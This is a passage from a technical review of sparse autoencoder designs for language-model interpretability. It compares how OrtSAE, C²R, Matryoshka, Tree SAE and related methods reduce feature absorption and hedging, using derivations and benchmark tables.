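Korznikov and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, about 70 of them active per token. The absorption rate was 0.17 (65 per cent) lower than with plain BatchTopK. The fraction of variance in the decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE was also 0.06 (15 per cent) lower, which suggests fewer composite latents.

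*OrtSAE* also reports more distinct features. About 9 per cent of OrtSAE's latents had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.2, compared with 1.5 per cent for BatchTopK. Dead latents could account for part of the difference. When *C²R* trained an OrtSAE dictionary of the same size on the same layer, 4.6 per cent of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06 per cent for BatchTopK. A dead latent can point in any direction, and a random direction in this layer usually has no neighbour with a cosine above about 0.1, so a dead latent pointing in a random direction would usually count as distinct.

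Penalizing cosine similarity has little effect on absorption when the specific component is strong. The latent that absorbed "short" in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. The 65 per cent reduction suggests that many absorbing latents have higher cosines than this one, or that separating the directions helps indirectly.

### Penalising a feature that occupies two latents

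C²R, short for Cross-sample Consistency Regularization, also uses the cosine between nearest neighbours, but multiplies it by a measure of how much the two latents fire. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on a batch of inputs, and let $\|Z_i\|$ be its length, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\|\big),$$

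where $j(i)$ is latent $i$'s nearest neighbour and $\rho_i$ is their cosine, with negative values replaced by zero.

The length penalty is larger for a partition than for a single latent. If one latent has total squared activation $A$ on some inputs and another has $B$ on different inputs, their lengths sum to $\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{B}$. A single latent covering all the inputs would have length $\sqrt{A+B}$. The sum is larger than this whenever $A$ and $B$ are both positive, because its square is $A + B + 2\sqrt{AB}$.

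Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent represents the feature on all of them, its length is 10. If two latents divide the inputs 64 to 36, their lengths are 8 and 6, which add up to 14. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, as shown earlier.

Exact copies, by contrast, don't raise the total. If two latents each fire at 0.5 on all 100 inputs, each has length 5, and the sum is 10, the same as for one latent firing at 1. The paper's abstract describes the method as penalising co-activation, but the formula doesn't measure whether two latents fire together. Only the weight $\rho_i^2$ discourages copies, by favouring different directions.

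For absorption, the calculation needs three totals of squared strength: $A$ for the general feature on inputs where it occurs alone, $B$ for the general feature on inputs where the specific one is also present, and $C$ for the specific feature. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the general feature that the specific latent takes over when both are present. The two lengths then add up to

$$P(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 B} + \sqrt{\alpha^2 B + C}.$$

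The paper's formula for the specific latent's direction uses the opposite convention for $\alpha$, but $\alpha = 0$ is the ideal in both its table of activations and its derivation.

Setting the derivative of $P$ to zero gives $\alpha^2 A = (1-\alpha)^2 C$, so the lowest value is at

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/C}}.$$

This is never zero. In the toy data of Chanin and colleagues, the totals for every 100 inputs are $A = 20$, $B = 5$ and $C = 5$. The sum of the lengths is 7.24 with no absorption, 7.07 when the specific latent takes over one third of the general feature, and 7.63 with full absorption. Minimising this sum alone would therefore favour partial absorption.

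In trained SAEs, *C²R* found a median $A/C$ of 81.56, which puts the lowest total length at about $\alpha = 0.1$. Its theoretical guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be above the lowest point, and it reports that 88.1 per cent of absorbing pairs meet that condition. For those pairs, reducing absorption shortens the total length, but only until $\alpha$ reaches the lowest point.

The cosine weight changes the result because the two directions are perpendicular when there is no absorption, which makes both the weight and the penalty zero. In the toy example, the weighted penalty for the pair is 0 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.71 at $\alpha = 1/3$ and 3.82 at full absorption, so it is lowest in the ideal case of no absorption.

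Some absorption can remain when the penalty is combined with L1. A small $\alpha$ reduces activation in proportion to $\alpha$, while the weighted penalty rises only in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the best compromise is a small positive $\alpha$. The same holds for OrtSAE's squared cosine. The argument doesn't apply to BatchTopK, where partial absorption frees no slot because both latents are still active.

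The experiments used BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token. To measure the harm to the model, *C²R* replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the effect on the output with that of setting the activations to zero. A score of 1 means replacing the activations leaves the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means it does as much harm as setting them to zero.

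| Penalty coefficient | Absorption rate | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain BatchTopK) | 0.199 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.952 |

The cosine weight and the restriction to nearest neighbours were both necessary. When the researchers applied the penalty to all pairs, absorption fell to 0.026, but the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.33 for plain BatchTopK to 0.57. When they removed the cosine weight, the output score fell to 0.844. A penalty on the lengths alone also discourages unrelated features from having their own latents.

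### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, keep general latents without comparing directions at all. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest. The loss for nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ is

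$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \le m_k} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2.$$

For Gemma-2-2B, the five sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the final one.

Suppose the inner dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" and only the outer dictionary adds one for "short". If the general latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction misses only the specific feature, so its squared error is 1. If the specific latent has absorbed the general feature, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on that word, so its squared error is 2. The outer reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

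In the toy data, where "short" makes up 5 per cent of inputs, full absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss and reduces the total activation by only 0.029. Absorption would lower an L1 loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.7, and a $\lambda$ that large would shrink an activation of 1 to 0.15.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents absorbed parent features into their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with little overlap. They then trained SAEs on a small language model for children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names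 and another that fired on female names without exception.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. With more active latents, the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction.

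The protection against absorption depends on a latent's place in the order. The loss penalizes a specific latent for absorbing a general one from an earlier group, but not for absorbing one from its own group. The last group holds more than half of the latents, so a general feature that is too rare to be learned in an earlier group, such as a category of chemical compounds, could end up there with its subtypes. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the group sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes put any two latents in different groups, but the fixed sizes scored slightly better.

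### Hedging in the inner levels

The innermost dictionary is narrow by design, which makes it prone to hedging. It has 2,048 latents for Gemma, well within the range that showed the most hedging in the study described earlier. Korznikov and colleagues cite hedging as a reason to prefer a flat dictionary with an overlap penalty.

The outer levels counteract hedging to some extent. Suppose the single-latent dictionary from the earlier hedging example is now the inner level of a nested one. Every outer level also counts the error that its mixture of the two features causes when the general feature occurs alone. Ignoring sparsity, the best weights are:

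| Arrangement | Weight of the specific feature in the general latent |
|---|---|
| One level with one latent | 0.24 |
| Two levels, specific latent in the second | 0.12 |
| Five levels, specific latent from the second onwards | 0.05 |
| Five levels, specific latent only in the fifth | 0.19 |

Hedging is worst for specific features that appear late in the order, because most levels have to reconstruct them without a dedicated latent. Giving the inner levels less weight in the loss would reduce hedging, but it would also weaken the penalty on absorption that protects the general latents. A Matryoshka SAE therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, which absorption scores don't measure.

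### Assigning children to parents

Matryoshka SAEs don't assign latents to parents. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) does, using top-level latents to route inputs to more specific ones. The top level must also reconstruct the input alone, and a penalty pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions. The stated aim is to avoid several latents for one concept, such as "dog".

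*Tree SAE* assigns every latent below the top layer to a parent or to an imaginary root that is always active. A latent can fire only when its parent does. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the parent must fire whenever "short" does, so an assigned child can't fully absorb its parent's feature. The parent could still fire very weakly, so the method also requires each layer, together with those above it, to reconstruct the input, as in a Matryoshka SAE. However, a latent elsewhere in the tree could still absorb the parent's feature.

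According to the paper, this loss guarantees that a parent represents part of its child's concept. In its analysis of one parent, one child and the child's concept, there are two kinds of good solution. Either both latents contribute to the concept, or the parent learns it completely and the child contributes nothing. The second solution has the lower loss, because the parent's contribution counts in two reconstructions and the child's in only one. A real parent also has to reconstruct its other cases, which limits this effect, but a common child would still cause the parent to represent more of the child's concept, which is another form of hedging.

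Fixed assignments also mean that a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. *Tree SAE* therefore reassigns dead children at regular intervals. It adds up the training loss on the inputs where each parent fires, then assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child. With losses of 60 and 30 and three children to place, the first parent gets two and the second gets one, so each child has a share of 30. In a test with four layers, this reduced dead latents to almost zero; without it, 8 per cent of latents in the third layer were dead. The paper still lists dead latents as a limitation of the design.

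The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and about 24,000 latents, with 32 to 80 active per token. Tree SAEs scored about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than either. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, so few were copies. But the gate doesn't prevent the unrelated parent-child pairs described earlier.

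### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once, so two similar latents can both respond to the same part of the input. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Find the latent whose direction best matches the input.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
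3. Find the latent that best matches what is left, and repeat up to a fixed number of steps.

At each step, matching pursuit subtracts the chosen latent's contribution, leaving a remainder perpendicular to that latent's direction. An exact copy of the latent has zero dot product with this remainder, so it can't fire at the next step. Matching pursuit therefore directly helps prevent copies from firing together.

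This method doesn't prevent absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains one direction for "starts with S" and another that blends "starts with S" with "short". On the word "short", the "starts with S" direction matches with a strength of 1 and the blend with 1.41. The algorithm picks the blend, which leaves nothing to explain, so the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate.

This may explain why matching-pursuit SAEs were considerably worse than TopK on absorption and splitting in *Tree SAE*'s experiments on GPT-2 small, even though they had the best reconstruction of all the designs. Their decoder directions were also more similar to one another. The paper notes that matching pursuit did well on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, where a Matryoshka SAE couldn't fully recover the structure, but this success didn't carry over to the language model.

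### Keeping the latents that matter to the output

Martin-Linares and Ling observe that Matryoshka SAEs still have redundant latents and differ between runs. With their method, Distilled Matryoshka SAEs, they look for a small core of latents that stay useful when training starts again. They estimate each latent's effect on the model's prediction loss with the fast alternative to ablation described earlier, and score the latent by the 99th percentile of the estimate's absolute value over many tokens. They then rank the latents and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score.

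The next run copies and freezes the encoder directions of that set and initializes all other parameters randomly. After seven such runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the selected sets from the last two runs shared 197 latents. As a control, the researchers trained an SAE with a frozen core of 197 random encoder directions. The random core's activity fell towards zero during training, while the distilled core remained in use. The distilled directions are therefore useful for reconstruction, but their survival isn't independent evidence that each run would learn them, because they are copied from one run to the next.

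New SAEs built around this core matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including absorption, but automatic descriptions of their latents scored much worse when the fewest latents were active. In the main experiments, core latents did not count towards the limit on active latents, although a version with a single limit for all latents showed similar trends.

The selection doesn't test whether two latents are copies. Copies divide the score between them, but both may still be selected. The core makes up only 0.3 per cent of the 65,536 latents, so the method relies on the Matryoshka loss for most of the dictionary. Finding the core took seven full training runs, though later SAEs can reuse it without extra computation.

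### Comparing the methods

*C²R* provides the best direct comparison, with five training runs for each of four methods on the same layer, data and width. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
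| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

All three alternatives clearly reduce absorption. Matryoshka has the lowest rate, although the paper's text attributes the lowest rate to C²R. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain. In a single-run test, adding C²R to OrtSAE lowered absorption from 0.061 to 0.052.

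The evidence on splitting is much weaker. An average of 1.04 latents per letter means 27 latents for 26 letters, while 1.10 means between 28 and 29. BatchTopK showed almost no splitting to reduce here, whereas in the experiments of Bussmann and colleagues it needed three latents per letter with 40 latents active per token.

Matryoshka's cost is clearer in the variance explained than in the output score. Korznikov and colleagues compared three of the methods on layer 20 of two models, with about 70 active latents:

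| Method | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Gemma-2-2B: absorption | Llama-3-8B: variance explained | Llama-3-8B: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.220 | 76.9% | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.015 | 72.2% | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.095 | 76.2% | 0.070 |

Matryoshka SAEs remove most of the absorption but explain three to five percentage points less variance, while OrtSAE removes about half and loses less than one point. Reducing absorption should lower explained variance somewhat, because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents.

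The ranking is less stable where absorption is already low. On layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, *C²R* reports absorption rates of 0.007 for BatchTopK, 0.003 for Matryoshka and OrtSAE, and 0.002 for C²R. These differences are too small to rank the methods from single runs.

No study compares all the methods under the same conditions. *Tree SAE* uses a different model, a narrower dictionary and TopK instead of BatchTopK, and its main comparison leaves out both overlap penalties. Martin-Linares and Ling compare their method only with Matryoshka and BatchTopK. Studies also use the same name for different measures. Korznikov and colleagues use "composition" for the variance explained by a meta-SAE, while *C²R* uses it for the average nearest-neighbour cosine. OrtSAE and C²R penalise that cosine directly, so a low value shows that the penalty worked, but not that the latents match the model's features.

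### Distinctions that training may erase

On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, C²R's latents had an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.078. The average would be about 0.09 for 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions, so C²R spreads its latents more evenly than chance. Some of the overlap it removes may reflect real relationships between concepts, because the model itself may represent related concepts in similar directions. *C²R* acknowledges that its penalty could suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

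If the separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" each have a direction that is an equal blend of the letter and its case, their cosine is 0.5, and an overlap penalty discourages learning both. Training can remove the overlap without losing information by learning three perpendicular latents, one for the letter and one for each case, but each token then needs two active latents instead of one. If few latents can be active at once, a single latent for the letter may give a lower loss, and the dictionary would no longer represent the case.

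This outcome would score well on the first-letter tests, which measure only whether a latent covers the whole letter. Output scores can help reveal the loss of a distinction that the model uses often, because its predictions would change. But these scores are averaged over many tokens, so losing a distinction that matters only in rare contexts might barely affect them. Detecting that loss requires comparing the model's predictions in those contexts when it runs on the original activations and when it runs on the reconstruction.
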